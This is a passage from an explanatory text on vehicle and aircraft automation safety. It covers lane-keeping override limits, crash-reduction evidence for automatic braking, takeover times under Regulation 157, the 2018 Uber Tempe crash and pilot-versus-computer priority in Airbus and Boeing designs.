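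The European rule covers only gentle drifts. A car travelling at 130 km/h that leaves its lane at an angle of two degrees moves sideways at 1.26 metres per second, about four times the drift speed the system has to handle at that speed. Ali and colleagues found that crashes and near-crashes happened at larger angles and lower speeds than ordinary departures. A car can therefore pass the European test and still fail to prevent many of the departures that cause harm.

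### Fifty newtons at the wheel

While the car is steering back, the driver must be able to override it with a force of no more than 50 newtons at the wheel. That is roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. On a steering wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres, the resulting torque is

$$50 \times 0.19 = 9.5 \text{ newton metres}$$

Steering a car with power steering along a straight road typically takes only a few newton metres of torque, so a correction at the limit would feel like a firm pull. Most adults could overcome it with one hand on the rim, but a frail driver or one with arthritis might need both hands and might struggle to hold the wheel there for long. Someone holding a spoke halfway between the hub and the rim would have to pull with 100 newtons to produce the same torque.

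A startled driver is probably strong enough to override the system but may pull too hard. If the system suddenly stopped resisting while the driver was pulling against 9.5 newton metres, the wheel could turn sharply and send the car across the next lane. The regulation therefore forbids any sudden, significant loss of steering support once the driver has overridden the system. For cars that correct their path by braking individual wheels, it limits the steering movement needed for an override to 25 degrees.

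The limit lets a driver swerving around a cyclist override the lane-keeping system, though drivers can't override every system in a car. It also lets a confused driver override the lane-keeping system when the system is right.

### Why acting usually beats warning

Automatic emergency braking involves the same choice. As in Regulation 157's rule for cut-ins, a car closing at speed $v$ and braking at $a$ can avoid a collision only if the brakes take effect when the time to collision is at least $v/2a$. For a car approaching a stationary one at 50 km/h, with hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, that minimum is 0.87 seconds. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a warning has to come at about 2.4 seconds. Many drivers at that distance are about to brake anyway, so a warning early enough to be useful often comes before anyone can tell whether the driver needs it. Automatic braking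 can wait until it is much clearer that the driver won't act.

Mueller reports in *Advanced driver assistance* that a 2017 IIHS study estimated that forward-collision warning alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27%, while warning with automatic braking halved them. The cars in that study are old now, but the comparison is still useful because few newer models have only the warning.

Braking that starts too late to prevent a crash can still make it much less severe. To show what a Mercedes's automatic braking could achieve, IIHS ran two demonstrations in 2013 in which the car hit the back of a stationary Chevrolet, first at 25 mph and then at 12 mph. The damage fell from about $28,000 to $5,700. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the slower crash involved only 23% as much.

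### Counting crashes that did not happen

The newest estimates covering many carmakers are in PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. The study covers 98 million American vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 and police reports from 16 states. It found these reductions in the crashes that each system is meant to prevent:

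| Equipment | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking for vehicles | 49% | 55% | 42% |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists | 8.5%* | 8% | 10% |
| Lane-departure warning only | 2% (not significant) | 5% (not significant) | Not significant |
| Lane warning and lane-keeping | 5% | 9% | Not significant |
| Lane warning, lane-keeping and lane-centring | 4% | 11% | 12% |

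*Crashes with at least a possible injury.

Nobody can count prevented crashes directly, and cars with newer equipment may cover different distances from cars without it. PARTS therefore compared how often cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often they were hit from behind. Automatic braking should reduce the first kind of crash but have little effect on the second, so the second serves as a measure of how much the cars are out in traffic.

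The counts in PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same data, show how this works. Cars with automatic braking struck 115,248 vehicles from behind and were themselves struck 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without it, the numbers were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. The raw reduction is therefore 58%. Adjusting for factors such as driver age, road conditions and vehicle age lowered this to 49% (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%).

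The adjustment matters because newer cars also tend to crash less for other reasons. PARTS had few new cars without automatic braking to compare against, so for model years from 2020 it assumed that earlier trends continued. The estimated reduction rose from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) used odometer readings from 8.6 million vehicles, which provide a check on the crash-ratio method. It found a 50% reduction in rear-end crashes, compared with 48% from the crash-ratio method, according to NHTSA's *PARTS*. Carmakers have an interest in these results and a vote in how PARTS runs, but insurer-funded researchers have also repeatedly found reductions of about half. Automatic braking for other vehicles has the best evidence of all the systems here.

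Automatic braking works less well where stopping takes longer. On ice that allows braking of only 2 metres per second squared, a car at 50 km/h must start braking 3.5 seconds before a collision rather than 0.87. Consistent with this, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with automatic braking made up an unusually large share of rear-end crashes on wintry roads, on bends and among older drivers. That study compared how common the equipment was in different kinds of crash and did not measure effectiveness, but the 2025 analysis found smaller reductions in all three cases.

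### Why the lane systems achieve less

Lane-keeping has a much smaller effect than automatic braking, though one slightly earlier study estimated a larger effect for lane-keeping. Scharber (2024), in *Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes*, compared American car models with and without lane-keeping in fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022. Models with it were 24% less likely to be in a fatal crash in which a single car left the road.

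The confidence interval runs from 2% to 42%, so that result is compatible with the 12% reduction PARTS found in fatal or serious crashes for cars with all three lane functions. Scharber also warns that other equipment sold with lane-keeping, such as automatic braking, may account for part of the effect. In the older studies she reviews, road-departure crashes of any severity fell by 8% to 15%. The reduction in the larger 2025 PARTS dataset is 5%, so the early figures were probably too high for the fleet as a whole.

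The effect is small partly because steering a car back helps only if the car still has grip and the driver can take over afterwards. In the recordings that Ali and colleagues studied, loss of control preceded 22% of the crashes in which a car left the road and 69% of those in which it left its lane. Mueller points out that many drivers in lane-departure crashes are asleep or otherwise incapacitated. A warning may not rouse them, and the car may drift again after one correction.

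Drivers also switch lane-keeping off, which lowers its measured effect. If 76% of drivers leave it on and the measured reduction is 5%, the reduction among those drivers would be about 6.6%, assuming that they drive similarly to those who switch it off. If only half left it on, the reduction among them would be 10%. Getting more drivers to leave it on would help, but it wouldn't make lane-keeping as effective as automatic braking.

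### Little evidence for continuous assistance

IIHS (2024), drawing on its own work and insurance research from its sister organisation HLDI, found little evidence that Level 2 systems also prevent crashes. In theory they should, because steady steering and a set following distance keep dangerous situations from developing. HLDI had found that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction.

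Insurance claims include many car-park scrapes that no motorway system could prevent. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) therefore looked at police-reported crashes in 17 states and separated motorway-type roads from others. She compared crashes per mile for Rogues and BMWs with Level 2 systems against similar cars that had only emergency systems.

The Nissan results don't show that ProPILOT prevents rear-end crashes. On motorways, Rogues with ProPILOT had 26% fewer of these crashes than Rogues with only collision warning and automatic braking. But on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use ProPILOT, they had 43% fewer. If the system were preventing the crashes, the difference should have been smaller on those roads.

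Something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible, although the software would have appeared to be the cause if the study had covered only motorways. The difference in lane-departure crashes on motorways was largest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have better headlights. People who pay extra for driver assistance may also drive differently.

For BMWs, adding the Level 2 system to lane-departure prevention was associated with 11% fewer lane-departure crashes on motorways, but the confidence interval, from 32% fewer to 17% more, is too wide to rule out a useful benefit or some harm. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. In newer evidence from PARTS on steering alone, cars with lane-centring had about the same reduction in road departures as cars with only warning and lane-keeping, although PARTS did not know how often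 drivers used lane-centring.

Several differences explain why emergency systems show a benefit and continuous (Level 2) assistance doesn't. Studies compare cars that have automatic braking with cars that don't, but they usually compare Level 2 systems with cars that already brake in an emergency. Level 2 systems rely on sensors similar to those used for automatic braking, so they tend to miss the same hazards. They may also encourage the inattention that IIHS observed in its month-long trials, which would cancel some of the benefit of smoother driving.

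The potential benefit is also small. Rear-end and unintended lane-departure crashes on interstate highways make up 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States. Drivers who used GM's Super Cruise had it on for an average of 40% of their miles on roads where it worked, and nobody used it in 28% of the cars that had it. At 40% use, a system that prevented all of these crashes while it was on would cut total crashes by about 2.4%, and emergency systems already prevent some of them. Cicchino concludes that Level 2 assistance should be considered a convenience until someone shows that it improves safety. That's fair, but it doesn't prove that the systems have no effect.

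### Why drivers switch lane systems off

In 2023, researchers checked the settings of more than 2,000 vehicles arriving at the dealerships of six carmakers. Mueller reports that automatic braking was on in 93% of them. Lane-departure warning was on in 57% of the cars that could warn the driver but not steer back into the lane. Of the cars that could do both, 76% had both functions on, 11% had only the warning on, and 13% had neither on.

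Drivers tend to disable systems they find annoying, untrustworthy or of little use. On most journeys automatic braking doesn't activate, but a lane warning may sound whenever a driver moves over for a cyclist or cuts a bend without indicating. A correct warning about a harmless drift feels much like a false alarm to the driver.

Earlier IIHS work found lane-departure prevention switched on in only about half of the cars, so acceptance seems to have grown. Auto Service World's *More drivers embrace lane departure prevention technology* calls the change a marked shift, though differences in the cars may explain some of it.

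Designers have several ways to make a lane system more tolerable. Drivers in a 2016 study were more likely to leave it on if it vibrated than if it beeped. Some carmakers let the driver make small steering adjustments without switching off lane-centring. The default setting matters too. In the Rogues that Cicchino studied, drivers had to turn lane-departure prevention on for every trip, and she suspects that this reduced its use and its effect. The EU requires the system to be on by default, so a driver who doesn't want it has to turn it off every time.

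### Braking for nothing

Phantom braking, in which a car brakes for a hazard that isn't there, is more dangerous than a false lane warning. It can happen when radar picks up a metal sign or bridge, or when a camera mistakes a shadow for an object. It can also happen on a bend, when a parked car is directly ahead but the road curves away from it.

The danger depends largely on how long the braking lasts. Suppose a car at 100 km/h brakes at 8 metres per second squared for half a second and then releases. The driver behind is following 28 metres (one second) back and takes 1.5 seconds to respond. In that time the gap shrinks by about 5 metres. If the car brakes to a standstill instead, the same driver will hit it even with equally strong brakes, because the reaction time is longer than the one-second gap.

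If false stops were common and severe, cars with automatic braking should be hit from behind more often. PARTS checked this against mileage and found that other vehicles struck them either less often or about as often as cars without it. This is reassuring overall, but each of the nine carmakers supplied data on only two models, and an average could hide one bad design. The comparison also leaves out stops that frightened someone without causing a crash.

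A designer can reduce false stops by requiring a camera and radar to agree before the car brakes hard, but the car may then miss a real hazard that only one of them detects. Combining sensors well can also let a system work over a wider range of speeds. In Cicchino's study, some BMWs with radar alone braked automatically only up to 35 mph, while versions with radar and a camera covered the full speed range.

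American regulators want automatic braking to work at much higher speeds. A rule NHTSA finalised in 2024 requires nearly all new light vehicles to warn and brake for a vehicle ahead at up to 90 mph, and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph, in daylight and in the dark. To avoid hitting a stationary car from 90 mph, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared would have to start about 100 metres away. At that distance, a small error in estimating the road's curve can make the system place an object in the wrong lane, so requiring cars to brake earlier raises the risk of false stops.

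NHTSA delayed tougher safety ratings until the 2027 model year after carmakers said they needed more time to meet stricter criteria for automatic braking and avoiding pedestrians, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). The agency is also seeking to move the deadline for the braking rule from September 2029 to 2031. Extra time would be worthwhile if carmakers used it to reduce false stops at high speed, but each year of delay means more new cars that don't have to meet the tougher standard for pedestrians at night.

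## Giving control back to a driver in time

Automatic braking requires no action from the driver, so it can wait until a crash is close. A Level 3 car that reaches its system boundaries has to issue a takeover request much earlier, because the driver may be reading e-mail. Its designers must decide how long the driver gets to respond and what the car does if the driver doesn't.

### From the request to a steady car

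Suppose a woman is answering a message on her phone when the takeover request sounds. She has to notice it and realise what it means. She looks up, puts the phone down, and gets her hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. Then she has to understand the scene, including the traffic behind and beside her, and decide whether to brake, steer or carry on. After she acts, she has to steady the car in its lane. Some of these steps overlap, but at 130 km/h the car travels 36 metres every second.

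Most researchers measure takeover time up to the driver's first control action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 papers, gives the usual threshold as two degrees of steering or a tenth of the brake pedal's travel. A startled driver can reach either threshold without having looked in a mirror. The second mate on the cruise ship had control of the helm as soon as he switched off the automatic system, but his steering made the ship's swings worse.

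Some experiments in the review suggest that drivers take about the same time to get their hands and feet into position whatever the situation, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. If so, the first touch of the wheel is weak evidence that the driver has understood the scene.

### What 129 experiments found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. These produced 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The mean of the averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures variation between experimental conditions, not between individual drivers.

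The researchers analysed the data in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone in the hand. This is the best way to isolate a cause, but each comparison rested on 17 experiments at most. They also looked for correlations across all 520 averages, which uses more data but mixes up features that tend to occur together. Finally, they fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The estimated changes in mean takeover time are:

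| Change | Within experiments | Across experiments | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low instead of high urgency | +1.35 s* | +1.70 s | +1.28 s |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | +1.07 s | +0.56 s |
| Task that occupies the eyes | +0.29 s | +0.40 s | +0.20 s |
| Request that includes a sound | −1.41 s† | +0.47 s | −0.51 s |

*Longer against shorter time budgets. †Against a purely visual request.

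The last row shows why one method would not have been enough. Comparisons between experiments make audible requests seem to slow drivers down, probably because Level 3 experiments used them more often and also tended to give drivers more time. The other two methods mostly avoid this problem, and both show that sound helps.

The estimates for a handheld device differ by a factor of more than two, but all show an effect in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use one if a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

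Age had no clear effect on takeover time in six experiments that compared younger and older groups, in one case with mean ages of 20 and 70. Older people have slower reflexes, but takeover time also depends on how soon a driver chooses to act, and a cautious driver may act early. Results varied between experiments, and in one that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones took 3.61.

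A later meta-analysis of 51 studies also found that drivers respond faster when they get a request. It found that takeover times were about 11% shorter with each step up in traffic volume, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer when they had to allow for other road users. Busy traffic may keep drivers alert but also give them more to check, so the result could depend on the scenario. The later analysis also associated shorter takeover times with harder braking and swerving, more wandering within the lane, and a moderate increase in crashes.

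### Longer budgets

A fast takeover can be a bad one. Drivers who have more time use some of it to check the mirrors and adjust their seating position. In a 2013 experiment, drivers took over after an average of 2.10 seconds when they had five seconds before reaching the hazard, and after 2.89 seconds when they had seven. Liang and colleagues found that giving drivers more time generally leads to slower but steadier takeovers and fewer crashes.

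Giving the driver more warning eventually stops helping. At 130 km/h, a driver who gets a takeover request 30 seconds ahead is still more than a kilometre from the problem and, seeing nothing unusual, may think it is a false alarm. The published version of the review, by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), describes an inverted U, in which outcomes improve once the time budget exceeds the takeover time and get worse when the budget becomes needlessly long. Nobody has yet established which time budget gives the best outcomes.

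Researchers have most often given drivers seven seconds to take over, but the 2013 experiment found that drivers given that long still had a poor grasp of the situation. Recommendations range from five to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the particular driver will need in the particular situation, then add a margin. That is sensible when the car has time to spare, as it does before a motorway exit, but it can't give the driver more time when an obstacle appears at the limit of the sensors' range.

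### Simulators and volunteers

Only five of the 129 experiments took place in a real car. Volunteers in a simulator are in no danger, so they may feel less need to hurry than they would on a road. Most of the other biases make volunteers respond faster than ordinary drivers would. Volunteers know they are in an experiment about automated driving, and 92 of the experiments tested the same people under more than one condition. Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, but an owner whose car has driven itself for months without a request has neither advantage.

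The averages also leave out drivers who did not respond at all and include few who were drowsy. In the handful of experiments that tested the effect of closed eyes, drivers whose eyes were closed before the request took 1.19 seconds longer to respond.

Takeover times reported from real cars are shorter. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. These were presumably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter watching a film would take over.

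Researchers can better approximate that commuter's situation by hiding a human driver in a real car, so that the volunteer believes the car is driving itself. The volunteer then feels real motion and some real risk. But the experimenters can't let a dangerous failure continue, and an afternoon's drive can't reproduce habits that form over months.

### Why the mean is the wrong design figure

Takeover times are skewed. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a minority take much longer, and they are the ones likely to crash. The younger readers mentioned above had a mean of 3.61 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.79. A lognormal distribution is a reasonable model for such times. With mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, its parameters are

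$$\sigma^2 = \ln\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{m^2}\right), \qquad \mu = \ln m - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the share of drivers who have not acted by time $t$ is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For these drivers, $\mu$ is 1.17 and $\sigma$ is 0.47. The right-hand column below assumes, for illustration, that a driver needs another two seconds after the first action to steady the car.

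| Time budget | Not yet acted, per 1,000 | Not yet in control, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.61 s (the mean) | 407 | 932 |
| 5 s | 176 | 564 |
| 7 s | 50 | 176 |
| 10 s | 8 | 27 |
| 15 s | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the time budget equaled the mean, nearly every driver would run out of time before regaining control. Even with ten seconds, 27 drivers in 1,000 would not be in control. On the skewed curve, 8 in 1,000 would not have acted by then, compared with only 0.2 on a symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and spread. Reducing the number who have not acted to one in 1,000 takes a budget of 13.8 seconds, almost four times the mean.

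The rows for short budgets are too pessimistic, because these drivers were not under pressure and would have hurried if they had been. The rows for long budgets are probably too optimistic, because nobody in the sample was fast asleep. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe budget. No realistic budget is long enough for a driver who has fainted, so the car must be able to finish without a driver.

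### The handover under Regulation 157

The UN's Level 3 regulation is built around that possibility. In the United Nations text of 2023, a handover goes as follows:

1. The car issues a visual request together with a sound, a vibration or both. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops.
2. Within four seconds, the request must become more insistent and include a vibration or a similar physical warning.
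3. The car keeps driving in the meantime. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it.
4. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins its minimal risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure it may begin at once.
5. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may brake harder very briefly to rouse the driver, or after a severe failure.

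At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another nine seconds and

$$\frac{36.1^2}{2 \times 4} = 163 \text{ metres}$$

The whole sequence therefore takes about 19 seconds and covers about 524 metres. At 60 km/h, the limit in the original version, it covers about 200 metres.

For an event the car knows about beforehand, such as its motorway exit, it must request a takeover early enough to stop before reaching that point. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres ahead. For an unexpected event, the car doesn't have to make the request until it detects the event. If the lane markings disappear 200 metres ahead, the car gets there in 5.5 seconds, before the ten seconds are up. It then has to keep driving, perhaps more slowly, in conditions it was not meant for.

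During this time, the car must not depend on the driver to avoid a collision. It must be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it operates, and it must brake as hard as necessary if a crash is imminent. In many of the experiments, by contrast, a volunteer who did not respond would have hit something.

The regulation also partly distinguishes touching the wheel from taking over. During a takeover request, grasping the wheel switches the system off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road. When the system switches off, the car must not change to a Level 2 mode that keeps steering, which could leave the driver unsure who was in charge. It may phase out some corrective steering gradually to let the driver get used to the wheel. None of this proves that the driver has understood the scene,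 but it is a stricter test than two degrees of steering.

Drivers can override the car at any time, without waiting for a request to take over. They override the steering by moving the wheel firmly enough, and the speed by braking harder than the car is braking. But the car may weaken or block an input that would cause an imminent collision.

The car must also check that someone is available to take over. It issues a request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. Otherwise it looks for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before issuing a request. A driver who passes out just after the last sign could therefore travel for 45 seconds before the request and at least another ten before the car begins to stop. At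 130 km/h, the car would cover about 2 kilometres in that time, which is tolerable only because it is still driving competently.

### Stopping in a live lane

A car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during its minimal risk manoeuvre, so that it can reach the hard shoulder or at least a slower lane. It normally waits three seconds before moving over, which gives other drivers some notice. The regulation requires the car to stop where it reduces risk most in the circumstances, but allows it to stop in its own lane if it can't safely reach anywhere better.

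Most of the danger comes after the car has stopped in its lane, rather than while it is slowing down. A deceleration of 4 metres per second squared is about half that of hard braking, and an attentive driver following at a normal distance can match it. But a driver who approaches the stopped car at 130 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 147 metres to stop, and may have less than that on a bend or behind a lorry that swerves away at the last moment. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane, about 80 of them have to avoid the car in its first five minutes there.

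Stopping in the lane poses little danger in a traffic jam, because the traffic behind is moving slowly, so it was reasonable for the UN to begin with a limit of 60 km/h. At motorway speed, stopping in the lane is defensible when a failure has left the car unable to steer reliably to the side, since driving on would probably be worse. It is much harder to defend when the driver has fallen asleep but the car is working, because the car can still detect the road and control its speed. In that case, the car should keep going until it reaches a shoulder or a lay-by.

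### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, has backups for steering, brakes, power supply and some sensors, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) reports that the system gives drivers ten seconds to respond. The cost of the backups is part of why few people can now buy a new car with such a system.

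In February 2026, only the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS offered Level 3, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW sold its system from 2024 until the middle of 2026, for use in Germany only. Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW left it out of the updated 7 Series because of weak demand but is still developing the technology. Mercedes left its system, Drive Pilot, out of the updated S-Class in January and planned to do the same with the EQS in October. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its programme in 2025, according to S&P Global.

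Drive Pilot was also the only Level 3 system in the United States. According to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, it cost $2,500 a year there and worked on certain highways in California and Nevada, in daylight and good weather, at up to 40 mph. Buyers in Europe and the United States therefore seem to have no new Level 3 model to buy at the end of 2026, although cars already on the road may still have the system. General Motors plans to offer eyes-off driving in an electric Cadillac in 2028.

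China is moving slowly the other way. In December 2025 it approved two Level 3 cars for public roads, with limits of 80 km/h in Beijing and 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. A manager at Changan, which makes one of the cars, said only pilot operators could drive them and consumers could not buy them, AFPBB News' *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩* reported in February. Changan expects mass production in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Changan's Zhang Xiaoyu* (2026). A mandatory Chinese safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars takes effect on 1 July 2027.

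BMW's Level 2 replacement for its Level 3 system costs about €1,450 and works hands-free at up to 130 km/h, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). It is a better deal for most buyers, but a Level 2 car may not issue a takeover request before it makes a mistake.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash reconstructs the last seconds:

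| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 s | The software identified an imminent collision, but a built-in delay held back the brakes |
| 0.2 s | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow |
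| 0.02 s | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked about 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The alarm came too late for the operator to take over. The fastest average takeover time in the 129 experiments was 0.69 seconds, more than three times as long as she had. Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake violently for false alarms, a concern that also limits automatic braking in ordinary cars. Uber relied on the operator to handle real emergencies during that second, but the car gave her no warning in that time.

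An alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would still have been too late for most people. A usable one had to come several seconds earlier, when the software had detected Herzberg but had not determined that she was crossing. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not use them to predict her path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. However much warning time designers intend to give, a system can't alert the driver to a hazard it has not recognised.

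The operator had been watching her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Both criticisms seem right. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, who was left to do the monitoring that Bainbridge had described as impossible to sustain. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever its software was driving, so no other system in the car could brake if the operator didn't.

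## Who prevails when person and machine disagree

Uber avoided one possible conflict by disabling the Volvo's automatic braking. In most machines, a person and one or more automatic systems can move the same controls at the same time, so the designers have to decide which command takes priority.

### Rules of priority

The simplest rule is that the person can always override the machine. A person can notice things that no sensor measures, such as a police officer waving traffic across a solid line, and is usually responsible for the result. Doty could not have steered clear of the train without this rule. But the rule treats deliberate and mistaken inputs alike, so a driver who means to brake but presses the accelerator gets full power.

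Alternatively, the machine can prevail only when a person's command would cause, say, a stall or an imminent crash. The computer then limits the command. This suits errors that hardly anyone makes on purpose and that a computer can catch in a fraction of a second. But a false sensor reading can put the limit in the wrong place.

When a person and a machine disagree, some designs give control to whichever acts last or pushes harder. The person then doesn't have to find a switch in an emergency, and the force of a push is decent evidence of how much they mean it. However, a startled person may push hard in the wrong direction, and a machine that can repeat its command indefinitely may act last because it doesn't tire.

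Priority can also depend on the command. A factory's emergency stop overrides every other command, but its start button doesn't. Under Regulation 157, a driver's input can lose priority if it would cause an imminent collision.

### Pedals and steering under Regulation 171

Regulation 171, UNECE's rule for Level 2 cars, puts the driver first. Under its original text, drivers must be able to override the system safely, or switch it off, at any time. The system may stay on during an override if the driver's input has priority. What happens next depends on the control:

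| Driver's action | What it overrides | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Speed control | Speed control stays off until the driver takes a separate action |
| Accelerates harder than the system | Speed control | The system resumes, up to its current maximum speed |
| Steers, with a force of at most 50 newtons | Steering assistance | The system may allow small corrections, for instance around a pothole |

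The difference between the pedals makes sense. A driver who brakes has usually seen a problem, and a car that sped up again as soon as the driver's foot lifted could drive into it. A driver who accelerates to join a motorway probably wants the assistance back afterwards. But braking doesn't necessarily switch off the steering assistance, so a driver may brake and wrongly assume they have taken over the whole car.

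Emergency braking takes priority over the Level 2 software, which must not suppress it. If emergency braking stops the car, the software can't drive off again without the driver's input.

Priority over the system doesn't help a driver who has no time to use it. Suppose a car in the middle of its lane wrongly starts to steer towards the next one, but stays within the regulation's ordinary limits for lane-keeping. Its sideways acceleration may then increase by 5 metres per second squared each second, up to 3 metres per second squared. If the side of the car starts 0.85 metres from the line, it reaches the line in about one second. After 1.5 seconds, the car has moved 2.2 metres sideways, well into the next lane. The regulation therefore also requires the car's actions to remain controllable, allowing for the driver's reaction time. Manufacturers can meet this requirement by limiting how hard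 the system steers or by keeping the car further from traffic alongside.

### Systems that share the steering

Carmakers differ on whether a small steering input should switch off lane-centring. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used one of four systems. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist keep helping while the driver adjusts the car's position in the lane. Tesla's Autopilot stops, and the driver has to reactivate it. GM's Super Cruise also stops, but can resume by itself once the driver re-centres the car in the lane and stops steering.

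The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. In one, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. In another, the pickup and trailer were weaving in and out of their lane. Owners of the systems that share steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel when passing the steady pickup, and 48% less likely when passing the weaving one. They were also 26% and 29% more likely, respectively, to say they would steer to one side.

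Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers get tired of reactivating a system every time they steer. That is plausible, particularly because most owners thought their system shared the steering whether or not it did, so their answers may reflect habit more than knowledge.

Each group included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, which helps balance the comparison. But with only two brands in each group, the difference could come from the kind of people who buy them. The survey also measured intentions, and people who say they would grab the wheel may not do it at the end of a long drive. Even so, sharing the steering seems the better default, because a driver who can nudge the car without losing its steering assistance has less reason to put off a correction.

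### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Aircraft designers have argued for decades about whether the pilot or the computer should have the final say. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the two main manufacturers. Airbus sets hard limits, which block pilot commands that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Boeing sets soft limits, which the pilot can override despite warnings and resistance.

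When an Airbus's protections are working, its computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Raising this angle increases lift up to a point, beyond which the wing stalls and loses lift. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get the largest angle the computers allow, without having to judge where the stall begins. In a Boeing, the pilot has to judge it, helped by warnings and a control column that becomes harder to pull.

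The case for soft limits is that exceeding a limit may be the least bad option. The 747 crew who fell into a spiralling dive from 41,000 feet pulled about 5 g while recovering, roughly twice what an Airbus's limits allow. The recovery bent the aircraft, but they survived. But an Airbus's limits might also have prevented the aircraft from rolling so far.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both approaches work when a manufacturer applies them consistently across design, training and operation, and both companies' safety records support this. The two approaches are also more similar than people tend to think. Under Airbus's own principles, automation must not work against the pilot within the normal range unless absolutely necessary for safety.

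### The 737 MAX

Boeing departed from its usual approach on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that pilots normally adjust, or "trim", to balance the aircraft.

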